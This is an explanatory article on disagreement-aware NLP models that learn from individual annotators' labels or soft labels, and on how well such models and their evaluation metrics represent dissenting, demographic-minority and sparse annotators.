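# Whether disagreement-aware models serve minority annotators

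## Minority annotators and the models meant to represent them

Disagreement-aware models are machine-learning models that learn from the individual labels annotators gave each item in a dataset, or from the distribution of those labels. Models are usually trained on a single label per item, which combines the annotators' answers. Most of the work on disagreement-aware models is in natural language processing (NLP) and concerns questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether a comment is toxic, whether a reply is ironic, or whether a post is hate speech or merely rude.

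Annotators, the people who label data, are often crowd workers on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and several of them usually judge the same item. When they disagree, the makers of the dataset normally take a majority vote. Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, describe merging labels into a single "ground truth" as the dominant practice and say that it suppresses minority perspectives. The alternative, perspectivism, keeps every annotator's label and tries to model the different points of view.

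A disagreement-aware model can train on an annotator's labels and still predict that annotator's labels badly. Keeping everyone's labels therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will represent outvoted annotators, though the hope that it will is reasonable and explains much of the approach's appeal.

### The table of labels

The raw data form a table with a row for each item and a column for each annotator. Each cell holds the label that the annotator gave the item, which many papers write as y_ij for item i and annotator j. Most cells are empty because hardly anyone can afford to have every annotator read every item.

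When labels are arranged in a table of items by annotators, a larger pool of annotators tends to leave more of the cells empty. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021) uses three such tables. In the hate-speech table, 18 annotators gave 86,529 labels to 27,665 posts, which fills about 17% of the cells. The emotion table has 82 annotators and is about 4% full, and the sentiment table has 1,481 annotators and is about 0.3% full. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) collected five ratings for each of 107,620 comments from a pool of 17,280 people, which fills only about 0.03% of the cells. A larger pool brings in more kinds of people, but it tends to leave a model less data about each one. Annotators gave an average of about 4,800 labels each in the hate-speech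 table, compared with 40 in the sentiment table.

This invented table is much fuller than a real one so that the votes are easy to follow. Five annotators judge six comments, with three labels per comment.

| Comment | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Eli | Majority vote | Soft label (share "toxic") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Swearing at a referee | toxic | | toxic | fine | | toxic | 0.67 |
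| 2. Joke about an accent | fine | fine | | toxic | | fine | 0.33 |
| 3. Threat of violence | | toxic | toxic | toxic | | toxic | 1.00 |
| 4. Joke about a foreign name | fine | | fine | toxic | | fine | 0.33 |
| 5. Harsh review of a film | | fine | fine | | fine | fine | 0.00 |
| 6. Swearing in a game chat | toxic | toxic | | fine | | toxic | 0.67 |

The other annotators outvote Dev on four of the five comments he labelled. The disagreements follow a pattern, with Dev objecting to jokes about foreigners but not to swearing.

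### What each kind of model keeps

A model trained on the majority vote gets only the winning label for each comment. Its training data leaves out Dev's four dissenting labels and any sign that comment 2 was contested (its annotators did not all agree) while comment 5 was not. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, count disagreement on 48.7% of the training posts in HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset with three annotators per post. Majority voting is still common. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, finds 48 that use a simple majority rule, 27 that bring in extra annotators from outside the original pool, and nine that discard the items on which people disagreed.

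One label per item is sometimes right. If a platform wants annotators to apply a written policy on what is forbidden, a dissenting label may just be a mistake. But if a dataset was made to learn how differently people read the same comment, the vote removes that information. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that the vote can also make labels inconsistent. Two posts containing the same offensive phrase may get opposite verdicts because different people voted on each. If comment 2 had gone to Dev and two people who share his view, its verdict would have flipped.

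A soft label is a training target that gives the share of annotators who chose each answer. Comment 1 becomes 0.67 toxic and 0.33 fine, and the model learns to predict those shares. The same method works with more than two answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), the report on a competition for disagreement-aware systems, describes four annotators who rated whether two questions about aliens were paraphrases, on a scale from −5 (not paraphrases) to 5. Their ratings were −1, −3, 5 and 4. The soft label gives each of these ratings a weight of 0.25, whereas averaging them would produce 1.25, a rating that nobody gave.

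The tally doesn't show who gave each label. Comments 2 and 4 both have a soft label of 0.33. Dev objected to both, but the figures would be identical if Dev had objected to one and Ana to the other. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out more generally that a distribution over labels identifies the items people disagree on but cannot show that one annotator differs systematically from the rest.

A model needs the columns to do that. A per-annotator model takes an item and an annotator and predicts the label that annotator would give. The usual designs start from a text encoder, a pretrained language model such as BERT that turns a comment into a vector (a list of numbers). They differ in where in the model they represent the annotator.

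An annotator head is a separate output layer for one annotator, on top of an encoder that all annotators share. In the version that Davani and colleagues built, training counts a head's errors only on items its annotator labeled, so each head learns from one annotator's labels while the encoder learns from everyone's.

An annotator embedding is a learned vector that represents one annotator. The model combines it with the vector for the text, and a single output layer shared by all annotators then makes the prediction. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) combines the two vectors by adding them.

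The LeWiDi competition treats predicting soft labels and predicting individual annotators' labels as separate tasks. Averaging good predictions for Ana, Ben and Dev gives a soft label for comment 2, but nobody can recover Dev's label from the soft label of 0.33 alone.

### Dissent, group membership and few labels

Papers use "minority annotator" for quite different kinds of people. A dissenting annotator often labels items differently from others who label the same items. A minority-group annotator belongs to a demographic group that makes up a small share of the pool. A sparse annotator has labelled few items, whatever their opinions.

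In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) measure each annotator's dissent and sparsity. The disagreement score is the fraction of an item's other annotators who gave it a different label, averaged over the items that the annotator shares with someone else. Sparsity is the fraction of all items that the annotator left unlabelled. For the group column, suppose Carla is over sixty and everyone else in the pool is under forty.

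| Annotator | Disagreement score | Sparsity | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.33 | under 40 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0.33 | under 40 |
| Carla | 0.25 | 0.33 | over 60 |
| Dev | 0.80 | 0.17 | under 40 |
| Eli | 0.00 | 0.83 | under 40 |

The term "minority annotator" could describe Dev, Carla or Eli, each for a different reason. Dev disagrees with the majority, but he belongs to the largest age group and has labelled the most comments. Carla is the only older person in the pool, but her labels have always matched the majority's. Eli has labelled only one comment, and everyone else gave it the same label.

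The scores can mislead. Ana scores 0.50 although she has never been in the minority, because Dev also labelled every comment that she did. Eli's zero rests on one film review, which Dev did not label, so Eli might still turn out to dissent as Dev does. The conditions are hard to separate in real data partly because it is harder to tell whether people dissent when they have given few labels.

Annotators can also disagree with the majority without holding a different view. Some misread the instructions or rush, and even careful people waver. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four NLP tasks. Dev's labels look like a perspective because they follow a pattern that a model could in principle learn. If he had clicked at random, he could have received a similar score, but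 his labels would have contained no perspective for a model to represent.

Whether a group is a minority depends on the annotator pool, not on society at large. Older people are numerous, but Davani and colleagues note that crowd workers tend to be young, so someone like Carla is rare among annotators. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) drew a sample of 5,002 annotators from the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, and 23 of them (0.46%) identified as non-binary. At the sample's average of about 22 labels each, those 23 people would account for some 500 labels across 22,360 comments, leaving roughly 98% of comments without a label from any of them. *NUTMEG* (2025), a statistical method that infers a separate correct label for each group of annotators, also has trouble when a group has no label on an item, and its paper leaves better estimates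 for such cases to future work.

An annotator's group does not determine how that annotator labels an item. The ecological fallacy, from which Orlikowski and colleagues take their title, is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. Annotators over sixty might judge swearing more harshly on average than younger annotators, but a particular annotator over sixty might still be as lenient as a younger one.

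Even careful papers conflate different kinds of minority annotator. Mokhberian and colleagues at one point use "sparse annotators" both for people who contribute few labels and for people who choose unpopular ones, although they later test the two separately. Lowmanstone and colleagues state that they study minorities of opinion and of response behaviour, not demographic minorities. A result about one kind of minority annotator therefore may not apply to another.

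### Where the concern came from

A 2021 paper by Prabhakaran and colleagues is a major source of the worry that majority voting underrepresents particular groups. They measured how well each annotator's labels agreed with the majority label on the same items, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the sentiment data, about a third of the annotators, more than 450 people, had very low agreement with the majority.

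Among the sentiment annotators, White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant gap. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

The result is modest given how much others have come to rely on it. The group comparison used only the sentiment dataset. Scores within each racial group had a standard deviation of about 0.26, roughly five times the gap between the group averages. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator would agree with the majority more closely than a randomly chosen White annotator about 45% of the time. The researchers also had to leave out every group with fewer than 50 members, including two Middle Eastern annotators and one non-binary annotator, so the comparison does not cover the smallest minorities.

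*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) extracts rules from each demographic group's labels and finds that most groups have rules that flag as unsafe some items the majority labelled safe. The rules captured less of the disagreement for women, White people, graduates and Generation Z. These were the largest groups in their categories, so their rules were already close to the majority's.

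### Labels kept in training and lost in prediction

All of this supports keeping every annotator's labels, but it does not show that a model trained on them will predict minority annotators well. Suppose a per-annotator model trained on all 18 labels in the invented table learns nothing about individuals and predicts the majority answer for everyone. It would match 14 of the 18 labels (78%), including every label from Ana, Ben, Carla and Eli but only one of Dev's five.

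The usual training procedure doesn't prevent this failure. Training lowers the total error over all the filled cells, and Dev's cells are a tiny fraction of those in a pool of thousands. The shared encoder also learns mostly from other people's labels. A respectable overall score can hide the failure completely, so the way fit is scored matters a good deal.

Eli has a different problem because one label is almost no evidence. An estimate based on so little tends to move toward everyone else's average, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. That average is a decent guess for an annotator with ordinary opinions but a poor one if Eli's opinions are like Dev's, and more labels from Eli would help to show whether they are. It is less clear that more labels would help Dev, who has already given more than anyone.

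Carla may face the opposite risk. A model that relies on her age may predict that she shares the opinions of a typical older annotator when her own labels agree with the majority. Xu and Jurgens warn that models meant to amplify minority perspectives can misrepresent them, and that predictions may reflect stereotypes when a group has few labels or the demographic categories are coarse.

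## How fit for minority annotators is measured

On the invented table of comments, the model that predicts the majority answer for every annotator scores 78%, but other reasonable ways to score the same predictions give results from 20% to 84%.

### Five summaries of the same predictions

Let c_ij be 1 if the model correctly predicts annotator j's label for item i, and 0 if it doesn't. Annotator j has n_j labels in the test set, N is the total number of test labels, and J is the number of annotators. The accuracy for one annotator is

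a_j = (1/n_j) Σ_i c_ij

The pooled score counts every annotator-item pair equally:

pooled score = (1/N) Σ_j Σ_i c_ij = Σ_j (n_j/N) a_j

The right-hand form shows that annotators count in proportion to the number of labels they gave, so a model can do badly on annotators who gave few labels with little effect on its score. Easy items also dominate the score. Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025), in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, note that most annotators agree on a large part of the items in existing datasets, which is why a model trained on the majority vote sometimes beats models built to represent individuals.

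The annotator-level score gives each person the same weight:

annotator-level score = (1/J) Σ_j a_j

Averaging the scores of individual annotators removes the advantage of prolific annotators, but it doesn't necessarily help dissenters. A group that makes up a tenth of the annotators still accounts for only a tenth of the average. In the invented table, the average is 84%, higher than the pooled score, because the model predicts Dev worst and Dev labelled the most items.

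The choice between pooled and annotator-level scores can decide which model looks better. Ignatev and colleagues compared a small network that generates adjustments to a language model for each annotator with the annotator embeddings of Mokhberian and colleagues. They used F1, which combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. On a toxicity dataset with 819 annotators, the embeddings scored higher on pooled F1 (80.0 to 76.2), but the network scored higher on annotator-level F1 (73.8 to 71.1).

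The worst-off score averages only the annotators whom the model predicts worst. If W is the tenth of annotators with the lowest a_j, then

worst-off score = (1/|W|) Σ_{j in W} a_j

With only five annotators, the worst-off is a single person, Dev, at 20%. Some researchers report a percentile instead. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gives the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile on Amazon product reviews. This measure comes from the leaderboard of *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark that tests models on unfamiliar data. A percentile doesn't change if accuracy falls further for the people below it. Neither measure shows who the worst-off are, and some may be careless annotators whose labels no model could predict.

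The accuracy gap requires the evaluator to decide beforehand who belongs to the minority:

gap = (mean a_j of the other annotators) − (mean a_j of minority annotators)

It contains no information about the level of either accuracy, so two groups at 50% look the same as two groups at 90%.

The slope avoids drawing a line between majority and minority. Let g_j be annotator j's agreement with others, which is one minus the disagreement score, and let ḡ and ā be the averages of g_j and a_j. The slope of the best-fitting straight line is

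slope = Σ_j (g_j − ḡ)(a_j − ā) / Σ_j (g_j − ḡ)²

A positive slope means that the model predicts people better the more they agree with others. The slope in the invented table is 0.96. A model that ignores who the annotator is should have a slope of roughly 1, because its accuracy for each person is how often that person sides with the majority. Like the gap, the slope doesn't measure overall accuracy. It can also hide the fact that a model predicts mild dissenters well but extreme ones badly.

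Lowmanstone and colleagues fit a similar slope, using error instead of accuracy and disagreement instead of agreement. They calculate disagreement from the training labels, so the test labels don't determine both who counts as a dissenter and how well the model predicts them. The regression also adjusts for sparsity and the number of test labels. Across 46 datasets and 15 algorithms, squared error, as a share of the squared rating range, is about 0.025 higher for an annotator whose disagreement is one standard deviation above average. On a scale from 0 to 100, that adds about 250 to the mean squared error. The regression gives more weight to annotators with more test labels, which steadies the estimate but reduces the influence of people with few labels.

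### When the average rises and the minority loses

Suppose a pool has 90 majority annotators and 10 minority annotators, each with the same number of test labels. Everyone within a group has the same accuracy, so the pooled and annotator-level scores are equal. For the slope, suppose majority annotators agree with others 85% of the time and minority annotators 55%.

| Model | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Pooled and annotator-level score | Worst-off score | Gap (points) | Slope |
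|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 60% | 78% | 60% | 20 | 0.67 |
| Model A | 84% | 50% | 80.6% | 50% | 34 | 1.13 |
| Model B | 62% | 60% | 61.8% | 60% | 2 | 0.07 |
| Model C | 86% | 64% | 83.8% | 64% | 22 | 0.73 |

Model A raises the aggregate from 78% to 80.6% because the 90 majority annotators gain four points each, while the ten minority annotators lose ten points each. Someone who looked only at the aggregate would switch to Model A, even though it does no better than chance for the minority if there are two equally likely answers. Unequal label counts make the minority's loss harder to see. If each majority annotator had 100 test labels and each minority annotator only 20, the pooled score would rise from 79.6% to 83.3%.

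Model B almost closes the gap, but only because its accuracy for the majority is 18 points lower, and its predictions for the minority are no better. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down and argues that it is a common result of enforcing equal performance between groups. Model C is more accurate than the old model for both groups, yet its gap is slightly wider. As Xu and Jurgens observe, measures that compare groups reveal disparities but don't determine which outcomes are fair. A gap is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy for each group.

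### The majority label as the answer key

Some evaluations compare predictions with the majority label, even on contested items. That can't show whether a model serves dissenters.

In a dataset with two possible answers and three annotators per item, every contested item has a vote of two to one. A model that gives one answer per item and matches the majority on 70% of the contested items must match the dissenter on the other 30%. Any increase in its agreement with the majority on these items lowers its agreement with the dissenters by the same amount.

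A per-annotator model could in principle predict the labels of both majority and minority annotators, but it gets no credit for doing so when it is scored against the majority label. If the model correctly predicts that Dev will call the joke about a foreign name toxic, that prediction counts as wrong because the majority said "fine". Combining the predictions into a vote before scoring doesn't help, since the other annotators' predicted labels outnumber Dev's.

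Scoring only the labels that differ from the majority's has the opposite flaw, because a model that always predicted the unpopular answer would get them all right. Dev agreed with everyone else about the threat of violence, and a model that represents him has to predict that too. The test therefore has to compare the model's predictions with every label a dissenter gave.

### Scores that rest on a few labels

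Even when a model is scored against an annotator's own labels, the estimate is imprecise if there are few of them. If the model's true accuracy for an annotator is a and the test set has n of that person's labels, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/n). The toxicity dataset on which Ignatev and colleagues found the reversal has about 2,800 test labels for 819 annotators, or 3.4 each. At a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error for one person is about 23 percentage points. The Amazon test set has 75 reviews per reviewer, which reduces the standard error to 5 points at the same accuracy.

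F1 can change even more sharply than accuracy. Suppose an annotator has three test labels, all "fine". If the model predicts all three correctly, the usual calculation gives a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each answer) of 1. If it predicts "toxic" for one of them, accuracy falls to 0.67 but macro-F1 falls to 0.4, because the F1 for "toxic" is zero and makes up half the average.

Averaging over many annotators cancels much of this noise, but not in a worst-off score, because the evaluator picks the people with the lowest measured scores, and many of them score low by chance. If a model is equally accurate for 100 annotators, with a true accuracy of 75% and four test labels each, chance alone will leave about five of them with no more than one correct prediction, and the lowest tenth will average about 36%. With 75 labels each, the lowest tenth would still average only about 66%.

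Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the same problem for differences between groups. They examined six common summaries of inequality, including the difference between the best and worst group, and found that all six exaggerate it when groups have few test cases. For the variance of the scores the excess has an exact form:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

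They correct for this by estimating the last term and subtracting it. Resampling the data to get a margin of error doesn't solve the problem by itself. In simulations with 100 equally well-served groups, the 95% intervals around the uncorrected variance never included the true value of zero. Intervals from a version that also corrected for the noise from resampling included it 99.7% of the time.

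The same reasoning applies if each annotator is treated as a group, but the correction needs care with tiny samples because the simplest estimate of the squared standard error, a_j(1 − a_j)/n_j, is always zero for someone with a single test label. For a worst-off score, an evaluator can choose the lowest-scoring tenth of annotators on half of the test labels and score them on the other half. In the pool of equally well-served annotators, that would bring the expected score back to 75%. However, each half has fewer labels than the full set, so the evaluator will miss some people whom the model serves badly.

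### Two-step scoring and its blind spot

Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023), in *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation*, compute macro-F1 separately for each annotator and then average the results. They also report the best- and worst-predicted annotators. They use three datasets, each with five annotators, covering whether an argument is concrete, whether a conclusion is valid, and whether a conclusion is novel. For validity, the most active annotator has 524 test labels and the least active has 68. The least active annotator would account for about 4% of a score that pooled all labels, but accounts for a fifth of the averaged score.

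The best-performing model on all three tasks combines a shared text encoder with annotator embeddings. Its design is based on recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from the behaviour of similar users. On validity it averaged 66.0, against 47.6 for a model trained on the majority vote. For the worst-predicted annotator it scored 56.1, against 37.0 for the majority-vote model.

Heinisch and colleagues also found that the winning model gave almost all annotators the same label on any given item. Most of its advantage must therefore come from finding an answer that suits more people, which makes the result less clearly a gain for those whom the majority vote leaves out.

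In one of their examples, a short complaint about cars blocking a bike lane, one annotator rated the concreteness low, two intermediate and two high. The winning model predicted "intermediate" for all five and was right twice. A variant with a separate text encoder for each annotator was right four times, but on validity it had a lower average (62.1) than the winning model and a lower score for its worst-predicted annotator (52.6). A single example can't establish which model handles dissent better, but this one shows why predictions need checking for variety even when the annotator-level and worst-off scores are good. Xu and Jurgens describe newer measures that make a similar check, testing whether a model preserves the pattern of which annotators agree with each other.

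### PersEval: users the model has not met

A model in use will usually serve people who never labelled its training data. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) presents an evaluation framework for this situation, which separates annotators, who supply the training labels, from users, on whose labels it tests the model. The model may receive a user's demographic traits, a few of that user's labels, or both. It can receive those labels during training or afterwards.

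PersEval reports F1 pooled, averaged over users, averaged over texts, and averaged over the groups within a demographic trait such as gender. For fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa, F1 averaged over users was lower than pooled F1 on all four datasets with two possible answers. On a set of offensive tweets, a model with no information about users scored 0.665 pooled and 0.591 averaged over users. The metric may account for some of that drop, because F1 here covers only the "offensive" answer and is unstable for users who rarely chose it.

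Information about users helped most on DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. User-level F1 was 0.311 without any such information, 0.391 with demographic traits, and 0.424 with user IDs and a few labels from each user.

The F1 scores by trait are averages over groups, so a gain for one group can hide a loss for another. For single groups, Lo and colleagues report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers on a text is from the group's. Zero means they are identical. They calculated it for two prompted language models, Llama and Mixtral. One type of prompt assigned the model a demographic trait ("You are Irish"), and another added five examples of the user's labels.

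| Dataset and group | Llama, trait only | Llama, with examples | Mixtral, trait only | Mixtral, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit tweets: Muslim immigrants | 0.138 | 0.302 | 0.193 | 0.174 |
| Brexit tweets: researchers | 0.151 | 0.518 | 0.198 | 0.229 |
| Hate speech: women | 0.332 | 0.221 | 0.281 | 0.211 |
| Hate speech: men | 0.310 | 0.236 | 0.295 | 0.212 |
| Hate speech: non-binary people | 0.387 | 0.208 | 0.282 | 0.193 |

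Models do not consistently fit minority groups worse than other groups. On tweets about Brexit, both models were closer to the Muslim immigrants than to the researchers under every prompt, although each group had only three members. On hate speech, Llama was furthest from non-binary users when given only a trait and closest when also given examples. On DICES, multiracial raters, a small category, had the highest divergence of the five racial groups in three of the four set-ups.

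These comparisons are rough because the figures have no margins of error and count unusable answers, including refusals, as an extra label that no human chose. The divergence also compares shares of answers rather than matching predictions to people, so if the model wrongly predicts "hateful" for one woman and wrongly predicts "not hateful" for another on the same text, the errors cancel. Errors can't cancel when only one member of a group annotated a text, so the measure tends to make small groups look worse served than they are.

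### How rankings moved in the 2025 shared task

The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition scored soft labels and individual labels on the same data, which makes it possible to compare the two rankings. For individual labels with two possible answers, Leonardelli and colleagues used an error rate that averages first within each item and then over items:

error rate = (1/I) Σ_i (1/m_i) Σ_j (1 − c_ij)

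Here, I is the number of items and m_i is the number of annotators who labelled item i. Every item counts equally, so the measure is neither a pooled score nor an annotator-level score. In the irony dataset, items have between 2 and 21 annotators, so a label on an item with 2 annotators counts more than ten times as much as a label on an item with 21. None of the official measures averages by annotator.

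The overall rankings for soft labels and individual labels were similar, with the same top four teams in the same order. The top three derived their soft labels from predictions for individuals. But the rankings differed on the irony data, which had 506 annotators. A baseline that ignored both the text and the annotator came eighth on soft labels. On individual labels, a similar baseline that always gave the most common answer tied for second place with an error rate of 0.316. Only the winning system, at 0.289, did significantly better. The team twinhter beat the baseline on soft labels but finished behind it on individual labels.

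A model can learn a lot about disagreement without getting better at predicting individual annotators' labels. If it learns that an annotator has a 35% chance of finding a reply ironic, its soft label improves, but its best single guess is still "not ironic". The organisers suggest that the large number of annotators also made individual prediction harder. Everyone in the test set had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for unfamiliar users, which PersEval was designed to evaluate.

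Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025), one of the participating teams, studied the effect of the metric directly in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*. They trained five versions of a model that differed only in how they represented annotators. On the irony data, two versions had almost the same error rate (0.323 and 0.324) but F1 scores of 32.5 and 38.0. A model can keep its error rate low by favouring the common answer, but missing the rare answer affects F1 more than error rate. On the sarcasm data, a different version did best on each of three metrics: average distance from the true rating, F1, and ROC-AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks the possible answers).

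Sarumi and colleagues conclude that the best model depends on the metric, but the differences were often tiny, and the best model could also change with the data. One of the five versions scored best on all three metrics for irony when the team evaluated it on development data, but it had the highest error rate on the competition's test set. Some of the changes in rank between metrics may therefore be due to chance.

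## Soft labels and the dissenting annotator

Soft labels put dissenting votes into the training data, but a model trained on them still makes only one prediction per item. A dissenting annotator gets the same prediction as the annotators who outvote them, so how much they gain depends on how far training moves that prediction toward their own label.

### Why training leads to the average

Let p_ic be the share of item i's annotators who chose answer c, and q_ic the probability that the model gives that answer. Soft-label training usually minimises the cross-entropy between the two:

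loss for item i = −Σ_c p_ic log q_ic

Because p_ic is a tally of votes, the same loss is also an average over the m_i people who labelled the item:

loss for item i = −(1/m_i) Σ_j log q_i(y_ij)

Here q_i(y_ij) is the probability the model gave to annotator j's answer. Every annotator contributes a term, but the prediction is the same for all of them. With two possible answers, the model can lower Dev's term only by raising the terms of the people who disagreed with him.

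Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, split the loss into two parts:

loss for item i = H(p_i) + D_KL(p_i ‖ q_i)

The entropy H(p_i) measures how divided the annotators were and does not depend on the prediction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the prediction is from the votes. It is zero when q_i equals p_i and positive otherwise. The best possible prediction is therefore the annotators' average, and its most probable answer is the one with the most votes.

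Squared error has the same optimum. If t_ij is 1 when annotator j chose "toxic" and 0 otherwise, t̄_i is the average of those values, and q_i is the predicted probability of "toxic", then

(1/m_i) Σ_j (t_ij − q_i)² = (t̄_i − q_i)² + variance of the votes

Only the first term depends on the model, and it disappears when q_i equals the average vote.

Some researchers skip the tally and give the model each annotator's label as a separate example, without identifying the annotator. The loss is the same as with the tally, except that items with more annotators count for more. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large 2025 comparison in which these two simple methods beat more complex ones. That comparison scored the overlap between predicted and human distributions. The paper points out that this tests calibration (whether the probabilities match the votes),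 not the quality of the decisions.

### A vote of two to one

In the invented table, two annotators labeled comment 4, the joke about a foreign name, "fine", and Dev labeled it "toxic". A model that fits the majority vote perfectly gives "toxic" a probability of 0, while one that fits the soft label perfectly gives it 1/3. The table shows the squared error for each annotator.

| | Ana ("fine") | Carla ("fine") | Dev ("toxic") | Average |
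|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote model, 0% toxic | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Soft-label model, 33% toxic | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.222 |
| Top answer correct under either model? | yes | yes | no | |

Dev's loss falls by more than half, while Ana's and Carla's rise slightly. The new average loss, 0.222, equals the variance of the votes, so no single prediction could lower it further. Yet the top answer from both models is "fine", so their accuracy for Dev on this comment is zero.

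The dissenter gains less as the vote becomes more lopsided. If one annotator in ten dissents, the soft-label model gives the dissenting answer a probability of 0.1, and the dissenter's squared error falls only from 1 to 0.81.

A platform could act on the probability instead of the top answer, for example by flagging any comment with at least a 30% chance of being toxic. That would catch both of the jokes Dev objects to, but also the two comments with swearing, which he considers fine. The swearing comments have soft labels of 0.67, higher than those of the jokes, so no cut-off can flag the jokes alone. Even if a model fit the soft labels perfectly, the best cut-off would match only three of Dev's five labels. A cut-off works better for someone who ranks comments the same way as everyone else but is a little stricter or more lenient.

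### Views that are missing from the target

A soft label reflects only the annotators who labeled the item. If a group makes up 10% of a large pool and each item goes to three annotators at random, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is 0.9³, or about 73%. The soft labels for those items omit the group's view, however closely the model fits them. With five annotators per item the chance is 59%, and it takes 29 annotators to bring it below 5%.

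The missing votes matter less when a model sees many similar comments, because it tends to predict the average label for comments it cannot tell apart. Suppose everyone in the group calls a certain kind of joke toxic and nobody else does. With three annotators per joke, about 73% of the soft labels will be 0 and most of the others will be 0.33, but they will average 0.1, which is the group's share of the pool. Majority voting would label only 2.8% of these jokes toxic. Soft labels therefore preserve more than three times as much of the group's view, though a predicted probability of 10% is still too low to change the top answer.

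This averaging cannot recover a view that depends on details specific to one comment. If only members of the group recognise a phrase as insulting, and none of them labelled the comments containing it, the model has no example of their objection.

### Better distributions without scores for annotators

Soft labels often bring a model's probabilities closer to the annotators' votes, as the mathematics predicts. Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on three datasets: ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another; POPQUORN, a politeness dataset with about seven ratings per item; and a set of ambiguous images. Compared with training on the majority label, soft labels reduced the KL divergence by 13% on ChaosNLI, 16% on POPQUORN and 32% on the images. The paper gives 32% as the average reduction, but that is the figure for the images alone, and the average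 across the three datasets is about 20%. The predictions also became more uncertain on the items that divided people most.

Accuracy against the majority label rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and didn't change significantly on the other two datasets. Singh and colleagues did not score individual annotators, so the results show a better match to annotators as a group but not which annotators benefited.

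Some papers claim more for minorities on similar evidence. Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) write in *Perspectives in Play* that soft labels ensure that minority perspectives are included. They tested two language models on detecting hate speech, abusive language, irony and stance. Soft labels brought the predicted distribution closer to the annotators' in all eight combinations of model and task. Their other measures, accuracy and macro-F1, compare predictions with the majority label.

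Soft labels produced their most striking gain in macro-F1 on hate speech, where BERT's score rose from 47.8 to 71.0. However, a model would also score 47.8 on that test set by always answering "not hateful". The baseline had apparently failed to learn the task, so beating it isn't strong evidence about the value of modeling disagreement. On abusive language, one of the two models lost 12 points of macro-F1 with soft labels.

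*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports a more favourable result. An enthymeme is an argument that leaves part of its reasoning unstated. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit ones, and majority voting tended to put these in the "none" category. With soft labels, the share of implicit enthymemes that the model found rose from 0.608 to 0.706. The two models also had different training objectives, so the disagreement information may not account for the whole gain.

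Soft labels can help recover a category that majority voting suppresses. This is valuable when the dissenters have noticed something others missed, but it doesn't show that the model predicts any particular dissenter well. The benefit also isn't universal, since Muhumuza and colleagues found no significant gain from soft labels on contested HateXplain posts.

### MuDAS and the cost on unanimous comments

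An average over all items can hide a gain on contested items and a loss on the rest. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, measured the two separately on MuDAS, their dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. For each dialect, the same three native speakers judged whether each comment was sexist, so a lack of labels cannot explain why a model fits any of them poorly.

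The annotators disagreed on 34% of the comments. Carelessness probably explains little of this. On 450 hidden check items with clear answers, every annotator was at least 95.3% accurate, and when 96 comments reappeared in a later batch, annotators repeated their earlier judgement 93.4% of the time on average. Some annotators called comments sexist more readily than others, with rates from 32% to 55%.

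Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic text encoders, MARBERT and AraBERT, in three ways: on the majority label, on soft labels, and with annotator heads. They trained and tested models within each dialect and on all three dialects together, which gives eight combinations of encoder and test set. To measure fit, they used the Manhattan distance between the predicted and actual votes. If s is the share of annotators who called a comment sexist and ŝ is the model's estimate, the distance is

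MD = 2|s − ŝ|

How annotators were represented made almost no difference to macro-F1 against the majority label, and the 95% confidence interval for the change included zero in all 16 comparisons with majority-label training. MD runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2. Averaged over the tests within single dialects, it was 0.508 for majority labels, 0.486 for soft labels and 0.470 for annotator heads.

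The changes were much larger when comments were split by agreement. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments in seven of the eight combinations and moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. The confidence intervals for all 13 of these changes excluded zero. For MARBERT trained on all dialects, MD fell by 0.258 on contested comments and rose by 0.104 on unanimous ones. Unanimous comments were more than twice as common, so the two effects nearly cancelled and the overall MD fell by only 0.007. MARBERT on Egyptian comments was the exception, fitting worse on contested comments and better on unanimous ones.

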